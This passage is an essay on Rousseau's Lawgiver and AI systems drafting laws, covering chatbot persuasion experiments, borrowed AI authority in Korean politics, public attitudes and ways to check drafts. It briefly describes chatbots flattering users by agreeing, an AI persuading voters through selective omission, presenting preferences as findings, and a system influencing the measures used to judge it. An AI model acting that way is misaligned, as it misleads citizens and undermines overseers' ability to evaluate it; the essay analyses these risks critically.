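*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models from 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, talking to a chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Campaigns do use videos of that length, but the chatbots had far more time and produced about 600 words, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots argue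 better.

In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against what the participant already thought. Half the conversations used the fact-based instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Model | People won over, plain instruction (percentage points) | People won over, instruction to use facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
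| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The estimates have standard errors of two to five points, so only GPT-5's fall is large enough to take seriously. That fall suggests that the persuasiveness of facts depends on the model that presents them.

Chen and colleagues then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten techniques. Naming sources and giving numbers had no clear connection with how far people moved. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative that week, had the strongest connection. Admitting uncertainty or explaining trade-offs went with less persuasion. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may hedge more with a listener who is resisting. But if admitting uncertainty and explaining trade-offs do make a chatbot less persuasive, that is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to explain a law honestly, because nearly every law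 has trade-offs and a system whose developers reward it for winning agreement would learn to leave them out.

We can't tell from these results whether the participants understood the issue better. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they thought they had learned, and those answers correlated with persuasion, but a person can feel well informed after hearing 25 claims of which ten are false. A better test of Rousseau's premise would ask people, after they talk to an AI, to explain a law in their own words and give the best reason to vote against it.

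### Machines that carry words between citizens

Some earlier experiments did not ask AI to argue for a side. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a heated online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither changed their position on the policy they were discussing.

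In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who holds that laws are legitimate when they could win agreement in a free and open discussion. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and opinions within the groups moved closer together.

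Rousseau only asks how the wise can speak to the people. The Habermas Machine instead starts from what citizens write in their own words and helps them see what the others think. It makes a poor Lawgiver because it has no knowledge of its own about which laws would work, and a statement that five people agree on may still be bad policy. But a drafter could use something like it before writing anything, to learn which sacrifices people would accept and why they refuse the others.

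### One pension reform, three arguments

Suppose a country pays its pensions out of workers' wages. It has three workers for each pensioner now and expects to have two in thirty years. An AI has drafted a law that would raise the pension age from 65 to 67, and the citizens will vote on it.

The AI could argue by proof. If a pension is 45 per cent of the average wage, three workers can pay for it with 15 per cent of their wages each, but two workers would each have to pay 22.5 per cent. Raising the pension age from 65 to 67 would leave about two and a half workers per pensioner, each paying 18 per cent. The country could also keep the age at 65 and either pay the 22.5 per cent or hold the rate at 15 per cent and cut the pension to 30 per cent of the average wage. The AI would also have to say who loses from a higher pension age, such as a roofer whose knees give out at 63 and who would wait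 four years for his pension instead of two.

The AI could take each citizen through this at their own pace, which no human Lawgiver could do. The roofer might follow every step and still vote no because he knows the law is bad for him. Explaining it again won't help, but an earlier pension for people in heavy trades might, so the argument should sometimes end with a change to the draft. Rousseau doesn't object to any of this, since he says only that reasoning fails with a new people, not that it is wrong. A modern democrat would want at least this much.

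The AI could instead describe an old woman planting a walnut tree whose nuts she will never eat, and ask the citizens what they are planting. On Planinc's reading, this is the Lawgiver's own method. The image may help people care about workers who haven't been born yet, which the arithmetic can't do, but it gives no reason to choose 67 over 66. A modern democrat allows politicians to talk like this because their opponents can answer with an image of their own, such as the roofer on a ladder at 66. She would probably allow an AI to do it on the same terms, if the figures came with the speech and everyone knew who had written it.

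Finally, the AI could talk to each voter in private and give her 22 true facts in nine minutes. It would mention the rising cost of pensions and the countries that have already raised the age, but not the option of paying 22.5 per cent. To a voter who looks after her mother, it would talk mostly about what happens to pensioners when a fund runs short. A modern democrat should reject this even though it contains no lie, because the voter would believe she had weighed the options when the AI had left one out. The method also fails the test for manipulation, since it would be much less persuasive if she knew what the AI had omitted.

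Rousseau can't object to the omission simply because it misleads, since he thinks a guide must sometimes show people things as they ought to appear, and he lets founders credit the gods with their own ideas. He could better object to its effect on the vote. He expects private differences to cancel out only if citizens have adequate information and don't confer. Voters who each talk alone with the same AI don't confer, but they all have the same gap in their information, so they err in the same direction and their mistakes don't cancel out.

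The experiments suggest that an AI could make nearly as strong a case for the reform in one published text that every citizen sees, since tailoring an argument to the individual adds less than half a point. The roofers' union could then read what the AI had told everyone else and point out what was missing.

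## Crediting the gods: borrowed authority

When every citizen can read a published argument, those who dislike it can answer it. The founders Rousseau admires avoided this difficulty because few people argue with a text they believe a god wrote.

In *The Legislator*, Rousseau writes that the Lawgiver can use neither force nor reason, and that this has in every age "compelled the fathers of nations" to credit the gods with their own wisdom. Founders wanted their peoples to believe that the power that made human beings had also made the city. The people would then submit to the state's laws as they do to the laws of nature, and so "obey freely".

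It seems odd that Rousseau considers people free when they are wrong about who wrote their laws. The likeliest explanation is in *Émile*, his book on education, also published in 1762. He argues there that depending on things does not harm a person's freedom, while depending on other people corrupts everyone involved. A farmer is not humiliated when frozen ground keeps him from ploughing, but he would resent a neighbour who forbade it. A law that seems to come from the gods is more like the frost, so citizens can obey it without feeling that a cleverer man is giving them orders.

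### Moses, Muhammad, Numa and Lycurgus

According to the Hebrew Bible, Moses brought God's commandments down from Mount Sinai on stone tablets. Muhammad recited the Qur'an as a revelation from God. Believers hold that both men passed on a wisdom greater than their own, whereas Rousseau treats them as having made their laws themselves. In Roman legend, King Numa met the nymph Egeria at night and took her advice on how to organize the city's religion. In the Greek story, Lycurgus went to the oracle at Delphi, which promised him the best of constitutions. Rousseau's later advice to the Poles singles out Moses, Lycurgus and Numa as the ancient lawgivers who most deserve attention, though his chapter on the Lawgiver mentions neither the nymph nor Delphi.

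Rousseau takes his general claim from Niccolò Machiavelli, whom he quotes in a footnote. In Book I, chapter 11 of the *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli argues that every founder of extraordinary laws has appealed to God, because people would not have accepted the laws otherwise. He thinks a wise man knows many useful things that he can't explain plainly enough to convince others. Machiavelli is discussing Numa, who he believes invented the nymph because he doubted that his own authority would be enough to introduce new institutions.

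Machiavelli ends that chapter with a recent example that Rousseau doesn't use. The friar Girolamo Savonarola persuaded the people of Florence that he spoke with God, though they did not think themselves ignorant or crude. So the method can work on a sophisticated people, whereas Rousseau confines it to "the first periods of nations". Savonarola's influence lasted about four years, until Florence executed him.

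### Tablets, oracles and birds

Rousseau knew that impostors could also claim divine authority. He says the founder's great soul is "the only miracle that can prove his mission". Any man may carve tablets of stone, "buy an oracle", pretend to have secret dealings with a divinity, or "train a bird to whisper in his ear". A man who knows only such tricks may gather "a band of fools", but he will never found an empire, and his follies will die with him. Tricks hold people together only for a while, and making the bond last takes wisdom.

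The tricks on this list closely match the stories about the great founders. Moses had tablets, Lycurgus had an oracle and Numa had secret meetings with a divinity. Oracles could be bought, and Herodotus reports that an exiled Athenian family bribed the priestess at Delphi. The bird probably alludes to a story Christian writers told to discredit Muhammad, that he had trained a dove to peck grain from his ear. So a citizen can't tell a Lawgiver from a charlatan by the miracle, since both may offer the same one.

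Rousseau describes the Lawgiver's great soul only through its results. He writes that Jewish law still survives and that the law of Muhammad has ruled half the world for ten centuries. The "pride of philosophy" sees only lucky impostors in the founders of these laws, he says, but a true political theorist admires the genius behind institutions that last.

### Warburton and the civil religion

Rousseau ends the chapter by disagreeing with Bishop William Warburton, who held that politics and religion have a common purpose. Rousseau replies that religion serves as an instrument of politics when nations are first being formed.

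Rousseau returns to the subject in Book IV, chapter 8 of *The Social Contract*. He still maintains that no state has ever been founded without a religious base, a point Ronald Beiner stresses in a passage that Planinc quotes. But he tells Warburton that Christianity weakens a state more than it strengthens it, because it turns citizens' hearts away from earthly things. He proposes instead a short civil creed that the sovereign would fix. Citizens would have to profess belief in a good and powerful God, a life to come, the reward of the just and punishment of the wicked, and the sanctity of the social contract and the laws. The creed would also forbid intolerance.

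The state could banish people who refused the creed, on the ground that they would make bad citizens. Rousseau thought that anyone who accepted it in public and then behaved as if he didn't believe it deserved death, because he had committed the worst of crimes and "lied before the law". The penalty is harsh, given that Rousseau had earlier praised founders for attributing their own words to the gods.

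### Does Rousseau approve a lie?

Strictly, Rousseau only reports what founders did and why. On his account, their claim that their laws came from the gods was false in the specific sense they intended, though it could be true in a looser one. In Book II, chapter 6, he writes that all justice comes from God, so a founder who has worked out just laws might loosely say that they came from God. But that would be true of any just law, and it gives citizens no reason to prefer one draft to another.

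Planinc offers another way out. Kelly takes religion to be the Lawgiver's main tool, but Planinc thinks Rousseau cared more about how the Lawgiver's language persuades than about the religion it conveys. If she is right, a founder could in principle move people with images and leave the gods out. But images can't make the law look like something no human being decided, which is what Rousseau uses the gods to do.

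So Rousseau does seem to approve of the lie, with some discomfort. He says in Book IV that national religions of the ancient kind rest on error and falsehood and make people credulous. He accepts the deception at a founding because he sees no other way to get people to accept good laws before such laws have shaped them. The deception fails the rough test for manipulation, since it stops working once people know about it. It also damages the vote, because a citizen who thinks God wrote the constitution will feel that voting "no" means defying God. An assembly of such citizens has much less freedom to refuse than Rousseau's theory requires.

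### Can lasting success prove wisdom?

The obvious objection is that bad institutions also last. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but that doesn't prove a great soul was behind it. Armies, geography and habit can keep a law going too. Good laws may also fail, since Rousseau admits in Book III that even Sparta and Rome perished. Evidence of durability comes far too late for the people who have to vote on the draft.

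Rousseau has a better argument in the same book. He says old laws deserve respect because the people could have revoked them at any time, and would have if they had stopped finding them useful. On this view, a law's survival is evidence of its quality when repeal is easy, as when a pension law has lasted through thirty elections.

When a founder credits the gods with his laws, people are more reluctant to amend them. The laws last longer, but for the same reason their survival is weaker evidence that they are good. Rousseau excuses the practice because a young people can't yet follow the reasons for its laws. That excuse doesn't apply to an established state, which has no need to borrow divine authority.

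### Human choices behind a real machine

An AI system can gain borrowed authority in three ways. Officials can present their own choices as the findings of a neutral machine, the system can claim authority for itself, or the public can attribute authority to it unprompted.

Rousseau's founders hid behind gods who, as he tells it, had not spoken. Officials can hide behind an AI more effectively, because it exists and does produce the text, so their story is partly true.

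Suppose a health minister wants to close some of a country's forty rural hospitals. She asks an AI for the cheapest way to treat the same number of patients, and its plan closes eleven. Had she asked for the cheapest plan that keeps everyone within 45 minutes of an emergency ward, it might have closed three. The arithmetic may be correct, but she made the decision when she wrote the question. When she announces that the analysis recommends eleven closures, the public hears a fact rather than her decision.

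A country priest in *Émile* complains that whenever someone reports a revelation, he finds only people repeating what others have told them, and he laments how many men stand "between God and me". Similarly, the people who trained the model, worded the request and chose which answer to publish stand between a citizen and an AI's answer. Unlike the nymph, though, the AI leaves a record. A government could publish the question, the name of the model and every answer it received, and critics could then run the question again with different assumptions.

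### "I asked Gemini"

South Korea provided a public test in October 2026. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that the head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency sat in on a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The agency can investigate the president and his officials, and the heads of such bodies had by custom stayed away from Cabinet meetings. The opposition said attendance would undermine the agency's independence.

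The next day Lee posted answers from Google's chatbot on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answers, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places the agency under the president's authority. They also called the objection sophistry and warned that keeping investigators out of the room would leave them unaccountable, according to Lim (2026) in *Stop saying these things about AI*, an opinion column in The Korea Herald. Lim knows of no earlier case in which a head of state cited a chatbot to defend a government decision.

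Opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won, of the main opposition People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could make the agency look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, also of the party, accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked about the corruption trials that the courts had suspended when Lee took office, and said Gemini had replied that of course they should resume.

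Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from a smaller party, jokingly suggested replacing the president with Gemini. He said Gemini would be an upgrade because it has no pending trials or criminal record and doesn't swear, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). The joke is a sarcastic version of Rousseau's superior intelligence without passions. Lee also complained that a few months earlier the president had chided Gemini for its odd answers.

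The president replied that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show how the criticism contradicted basic logic and facts. One of his secretaries added that he "only checked facts on laws" and had not asked the AI how to govern. The defence is reasonable for part of the post, since anyone can look up which ministry or agency answers to the president. But whether an investigator should sit beside people she may have to investigate is a matter of judgement, and calling the other side's view sophistry does not settle it. By his own account, the president already held the view and used the machine's answer to support it, which makes his post a fairly clear case of borrowed authority.

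President Lee's appeal to AI did not work for long. Within two days the opposition had turned "I asked AI, too" into a game, and Lim writes that Lee's method, rather than his policy, became the joke. In Rousseau's terms, Lee had bought an oracle that everyone else could also buy. The row concerned an executive practice, not the drafting of a law, but a politician could use an AI drafter's forecasts to borrow authority in the same way.

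Lee's appeal to AI failed because he made it openly, so critics could test the answer he got. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) contrasts him with President Donald Trump, who said in September that he uses AI but declined to say how. A leader who keeps quiet about the tool gives critics no answer to test, and neither would a government that relied on its own private system. If the United Arab Emirates' planned legislative system recommended a change in the law, an opponent could not ask the same system the opposite question.

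### When the system speaks for itself

Numa claimed to have a nymph's guidance because he doubted his own authority, whereas a superhuman AI drafting laws would have good reason to say that it knows better, and it might say so itself. It could present a preference as a finding, for instance by stating that only one pension formula is sustainable when it had ranked several by its own criteria.

Present chatbots mostly lend this tone of authority to whoever is typing. Lim attributes this to developers tuning them to satisfy users, which makes them tend to agree unless the user pushes them to object. That explains how one model could give a confident answer to each side of the Korean dispute. A model with a stable view of its own would be more useful and a more serious candidate for the role of oracle.

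Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite this instability as a reason AI should not make binding decisions. They argue that we can hold a person or an institution accountable only if it explains itself consistently, so that others know what to expect. Language models can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so their justifications do almost nothing to make them accountable for a choice. In Korea this defect was useful, because Gemini's inconsistent answers meant nobody had to defer to it. Better, more consistent models will remove that protection.

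### Who could resist a superintelligent judgement?

Revel and Pénigaud are most worried about authority that the public hands over voluntarily. They discuss systems that summarise what citizens want, such as the Habermas Machine, and ask why a very good one shouldn't replace voting. They cite Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

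Part of their answer is that superior knowledge alone doesn't make authority legitimate. People have to authorise it, and the authorisation has to be conditional, so that they can withdraw it if they think the authority has got something wrong. They then ask "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" If the answer is nobody, an authorisation that is conditional on paper becomes unconditional in practice. They call the result a new epistocracy, meaning rule by those who know most, and add that it would harm citizens' self-respect, because people would stop seeing themselves as having claims worth hearing.

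The word "deemed" matters because the argument depends on what people believe about the system, so it would apply even to a mediocre system with a great reputation. It would also apply under Rousseau's arrangement, in which the drafter only proposes laws. The citizens could still vote, but each would wonder what she could know that the drafter didn't.

One reply is that people defer to doctors all the time and keep their self-respect, but they can do so partly because another doctor can give them a second opinion. A second opinion on a superhuman system's draft would have to come from another such system or from citizens' knowledge of their own lives. A roofer facing a higher pension age has that knowledge, and the drafter may not. Revel and Pénigaud's reasoning seems right about questions such as how a pension fund will behave in thirty years, but less convincing about who ought to bear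 the cost.

### The AI penalty

All of this assumes that the public would regard an AI as an oracle. Much of the evidence points the other way.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas to match the adult population. They described discussions in which citizens work through a political issue, and twelve tasks involved in running them, including summarising, translating and keeping order. Each respondent was shown six of these tasks, picked at random, with three assigned to AI and three to humans. After each task, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part in the discussion and how good the process would be.

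Assigning the task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points and quality ratings by 0.29. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". It is reliable but small, about 15 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) for interest and 22 per cent for quality.

The penalty also varied with what people already thought about AI. It was slight or absent among those who saw large benefits in AI or few risks, and among those who thought AI could develop a personality, consciousness or a sense of morals. Each extra point on the scale measuring this last belief reduced the loss of interest by 0.10, so a person three points above the average would show no penalty. Borrowed authority would therefore work best on people who believe AI can have these human qualities.

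Respondents most disliked the use of AI to process information and arguments, but they rated it about equal to humans for fact-checking, which is what Lee's office said he had used Gemini for. An official could therefore borrow a machine's authority more easily by presenting his opinion as a fact that the machine had checked.

Studies of AI in government find a similar split. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, 21 of them on public administration. In one of these, Starke and Lünich (2020) found that people saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but objected less to AI that supported human decision-makers. Across the whole review, people were more positive about AI that adds to human abilities than about AI that replaces human judgement. An AI that can only propose laws is of the more acceptable kind, however much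 influence it has in practice. Biały and colleagues also note that the studies hardly touch on artificial general intelligence. People's doubts about the AI they know may not carry over to a system that has visibly outperformed every expert for ten years.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, including the Lawgiver's own task of drafting new political policies. Each person rated twelve uses, so only about seventy people judged any single one. The ratings could be predicted very accurately from whether people thought a use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether they thought it reduced accountability. That fits what Coglianese told NPR, that many people feel an "ick factor" about laws from a non-human author. It also suggests that people would object if they learned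 that a minister had hidden a choice behind an AI, since they would see this as dishonest and as a way to escape accountability.

The Americans with more experience of AI were more accepting. But *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey on how acceptable it would be for an AI to make particular decisions, found that acceptance was lower after chatbots had become common. Both can be true if people who like AI use it more, while everyone else reads about it in the news.

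These surveys measure what people think of AI when somebody describes it to them, not how they respond to its confident answers on subjects they know little about. In the persuasion experiments, the chatbots shifted the views of people who knew they were talking to a machine. A citizen could say that AI should never write laws and still vote for a law because an AI's forecast alarmed her.

AI can also make a decision seem more legitimate without posing as an authority. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw a decision that went against their stated preference. An AI had interviewed people about their experiences of the issue, and a display showed those experiences next to predicted support for the policy. People who explored the display trusted the decision more and thought it more legitimate. What they learned came from other citizens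 rather than a higher authority. But people can perceive a bad decision as legitimate, and a government could use such a display to placate those who lose out.

Aversion to AI therefore protects the public from one kind of deception but encourages another. Where people trust machines, an official gains by crediting a machine with his own choice, much as Numa credited a goddess with his laws. Where they distrust machines, he gains by presenting a machine's work as his own, as the councillor in Porto Alegre did.

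## Whether a people can judge a draft it could not have written

Even if every citizen has the text of a draft, and nobody hides who wrote it or credits it to a god or an oracle, the citizens still have to decide whether it is any good. Rousseau thinks a new people will struggle to do so, and only partly because they lack information.

### The paradox of founding

Rousseau writes that for a young people to appreciate sound principles of politics, "the effect would have to become the cause". Good institutions produce a social spirit, but the people would already need that spirit to choose those institutions. Interpreters call this circle the paradox of founding.

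When farmers share a river that runs low in summer, the people best placed to judge a good water law are those who already live under it. Such a law would give each farm its days to draw water and make everyone else close their sluices. Farmers who grew up under it have seen their neighbours keep to it, and would vote for it again. Farmers who have never had one see a rule that denies them water most days of the week and relies on neighbours they have no reason to trust.

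The circle is vicious only if a people is either wholly fit for good laws or wholly unfit. The farmers could try sharing for one dry week, see that it works, and then vote for a whole summer of it. Rousseau remarks in Book III that "good laws lead to the making of better ones", which suggests that a people can improve by small steps. A superhuman drafter makes this gradual approach harder, because its appeal is that it could offer at once a system that citizens might have needed generations to work out. The further a draft goes beyond what they have lived through, the less their experience helps them judge it.

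### Honig and Connolly

In *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007), the political theorist Bonnie Honig argues that the Lawgiver does not break the circle, even though he is wise without having had good laws to make him so. Only the people can accept his draft, so they must first decide whether he is a Lawgiver or an impostor. To decide that well, they would need the judgement that his laws are meant to give them.

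The people must also judge each sign Rousseau gives them for recognizing a true Lawgiver. If he performs wonders, they have to judge whether the wonders are real. If his laws last, they have to judge whether wisdom, luck or force preserved them. Honig points out that Rousseau concedes that people disagree about this in the same passage where he appeals to durability, since he is arguing with philosophers who think Moses and Muhammad were lucky impostors.

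Honig's *Emergency Politics* (2009) repeats the argument with historical examples. The Israelites, whom the Hebrew Bible calls "stiff-necked", changed their minds more than once about following Moses. After Muhammad's death, his followers split over who should lead them.

None of this troubles Honig. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib thinks Rousseau's Lawgiver replaces the people's will with a superior reason outside it. Honig replies that the Lawgiver depends on the people's good opinion as much as they depend on his help. Since any sign can be disputed, they can always argue and refuse. This is a good answer to the charge that the Lawgiver secretly rules, but it gives less reassurance that the people will choose well, because the freedom to reject an impostor is of little use to people who can't recognise one.

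Honig builds on the political theorist William Connolly, who criticises Rousseau for confining the paradox to the founding. Connolly says Rousseau "located the paradox in time", perhaps so that he could imagine a later time without it. After the founding, citizens supposedly will the common good, and whatever imposition it took to get them there is hidden. Connolly's example is the family. Rousseau wants each household to bring a single will to public life, so he subordinates women to men and then claims that this suits women's nature.

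Honig goes further and says that the circle returns every day. Children grow up, immigrants arrive, and settled citizens make mistakes or disagree about what their democracy is for. The state keeps teaching them norms they did not choose. An established country therefore can't assume it solved the problem when it adopted its constitution.

That seems right, but the problem is surely milder in an established country. A young woman who comes of age in a working democracy can learn from adults who have voted, sat on juries and watched laws fail, whereas a people at its founding has no such teachers. What these adults know is enough for judging most bills. It helps much less with a law unlike any they have known, and a superhuman drafter would presumably write many of those.

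### A drafter whose reasons nobody can follow

Experience would not help citizens who lacked the mental capacity to follow the drafter's reasons. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why it matters that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule are similarly intelligent. Citizens can ask an official for her reasons, follow the answer and dispute it, because she thinks much as they do.

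Rost calls reasoning opaque if it is hidden or people lack the tools to inspect it, and incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow it. COMPAS, which some American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, is a simple statistical model, but it is opaque because its developer kept the workings a trade secret. A judge's 200-page opinion is not incomprehensible, because a diligent reader can follow it. Rost expects a superintelligent system's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that humans can't.

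Rost's test case is a system with binding authority over a limited field, which human institutions can override and must periodically reauthorise. It still has structural failures on four of Rost's six tests. The main problem is that checks that normally work separately all fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its head, use their economists to see whether inflation is on target, and appoint somebody else. All of these checks would fail if the legislators could no longer evaluate the bank.

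Much of this does not apply to a drafter without binding power. Citizens don't need to override or shut down the author of a proposal, because they can vote no and keep the law they have. Rost's worries about scope and a single point of failure are also less serious if people carry out the laws and can do so without the drafter. But citizens who can't evaluate a draft can only refuse it blindly. Rost also leaves open whether advice can remain mere advice when the gap is very wide. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let COMPAS inform sentences but not determine them, and that distinction is real only while judges can form their own view.

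Ordinary people have to obey a law and judges have to apply it, so they must be able to understand its text. A superhuman drafter might arrive at a pension age of 67 by reasoning that nobody can follow, but everybody can understand the number. Citizens still can't check the forecast behind it, and they may not be able to check how a hundred plain clauses will work together.

People also judge many things they could not have made. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while with pencil and paper, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes a minute. If laws were as easy to check, it would hardly matter how the drafter found them.

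### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics now has a case of this kind. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge published no human-readable version because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At a hundred pages a day, that would take almost seven years to read.

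Mathematicians had confirmed the proof by the next day. Every step in a formal proof must follow fixed rules, so a computer program can verify the steps without understanding the argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a further check in which a second, independently written program checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

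The test also existed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months earlier. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib exactly, so he and Claude had not proved something easier.

Mathematicians have excellent reasons to accept the proof, but they could not have written it and are still far from understanding it. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

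The blog post *Inscrutable AI, Deep Math, & A Legitimacy Problem* compares government by AI to "deep" mathematics, whose conclusions non-experts accept because experts vouch for them, and warns that citizenship will turn into deference. The comparison makes government by AI look easier to check than it is. Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can run the checkers and will get the same result as everyone else. Nobody can do that with a constitution, because there is no agreed statement to check it against. People disagree about what a constitution should achieve, and its effects depend on how millions of people behave.

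Even the Lean proof needed human judgement, because experts had to confirm that the formal statement in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In lawmaking, most of the work is deciding what the text ought to achieve. According to Honig, Benhabib's answer is that laws should come out of fair deliberation and pass a moral test of whether they serve everyone's interests equally. That may be the right standard, but people have to apply it themselves, and they will disagree about the result.

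Some parts of a law can be put to something like a formal test. Before asking for a pension draft, citizens could write down that no worker should pay more than 20 per cent of their wages and that no pension should fall below 40 per cent of the average wage. The reform described earlier, with a pension age of 67, a contribution of 18 per cent and a pension of 45 per cent, meets both conditions, and anybody can confirm this on a calculator. But it meets them only if the forecast of two and a half workers per pensioner is right. The conditions could also leave the roofer with bad knees unprotected unless the citizens thought of him when they wrote them.

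### What a vote can certify

Even if nobody can prove that a constitution is good, many fallible opinions might together give a reliable judgment. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, made this idea precise in 1785 with what is now called the jury theorem. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and that voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

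If 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority of them is right is about 84 per cent. With 1,001 such voters, it is over 99 per cent. But if 101 voters are each right only 45 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority is right falls to about 16 per cent.

Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. The table shows how the 101 voters fare if some copy an adviser, who is also right 55 per cent of the time, and the rest decide for themselves.

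| Voters who copy the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 59% |
| All 101 | 55% |

Twenty followers are enough to remove most of the benefit, because they all vote the same way while the other 81 split almost evenly. Rousseau noticed the same effect in factions, and says that once citizens form associations, there are only as many votes as associations. By that reckoning, 101 people who all take their opinion from one chatbot cast a single vote.

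A superhuman adviser may be right far more than 55 per cent of the time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, following it is better than relying on the voters alone, who are right 84 per cent of the time. But the voters don't have to choose between the adviser's judgement and their own, because they can filter its drafts by voting on them.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are good. Independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time will pass about 756 of the good drafts and 16 of the bad ones, so 98 per cent of the resulting laws will be good. If the voters trust the AI and pass every draft, 90 per cent of the laws will be good. So voters who are barely better than chance can improve on a drafter far better than they are, as long as they form their opinions without its help, though they will also reject 144 good drafts. If the voters are right only 45 per cent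 of the time, they will pass 144 good drafts and 84 bad ones, and their laws will be much worse than if they had trusted the AI.

Ordinary voters may do worse than a coin toss when they judge a superhuman drafter's proposals, which could easily happen if a law's benefits are obscure and its costs are obvious. Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that the question has one right answer for everybody. That assumption suits readers of Rousseau who think the general will is a fact that a vote can get right or wrong. The theorem can apply to whether a pension fund will run out of money, but much less to whether roofers should work until 67.

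### Ways of checking a draft

Rival drafts help because it is easier to compare two proposals than to judge one. If one draft raises the pension age and another raises contributions, citizens can see that there was a choice to make, which they might have missed with only one draft. Each drafter also has a reason to point out the other's faults. But nobody is likely to question what the drafts have in common, and if their forecasts conflict, citizens may believe the more persuasive one.

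Independent experts can study drafts that most citizens won't read. By definition they know less than a superhuman drafter, so they can't vouch for its work the way an engineer vouches for a bridge. They can still find particular mistakes, and they can ask for a simpler version, like the plain rule that players preferred in the common-pool game. A people could reasonably accept a slightly worse law if its own experts can explain it. Experts who form their opinions by consulting the drafter add nothing, for the reason the table shows.

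Other AI systems could check the draft too. Rost's analysis assumes a single system and allows that several, checking one another, might do better. If three checkers are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them is right about 97 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. Real systems would fall in between, because they learn from much of the same text.

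AI checkers would be more useful for finding faults in laws than for approving them. A system could apply a tax bill to every kind of household and find that a widow with two part-time jobs would lose a third of her income. Finding that case might take a superhuman search, but any citizen could confirm it from her payslips. This is the closest that lawmaking comes to checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633. The method works only for faults that show up in a concrete case, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a law is good.

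Citizens could also judge the drafter by its track record, which does not require them to follow its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising basis for trusting such a system, but sees two problems. The system's interventions change the conditions, so it becomes hard to say what would have happened without them. And a system that understands the measures of success better than its overseers do can influence those measures.

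A record also takes a long time to build. To tell with reasonable confidence whether a drafter is right 90% of the time or only 80%, citizens would need to know the outcomes of about eighty of its laws. Few countries have adopted more than a handful of constitutions. Developers often replace their models, so a good record may belong to a system that is no longer in use.

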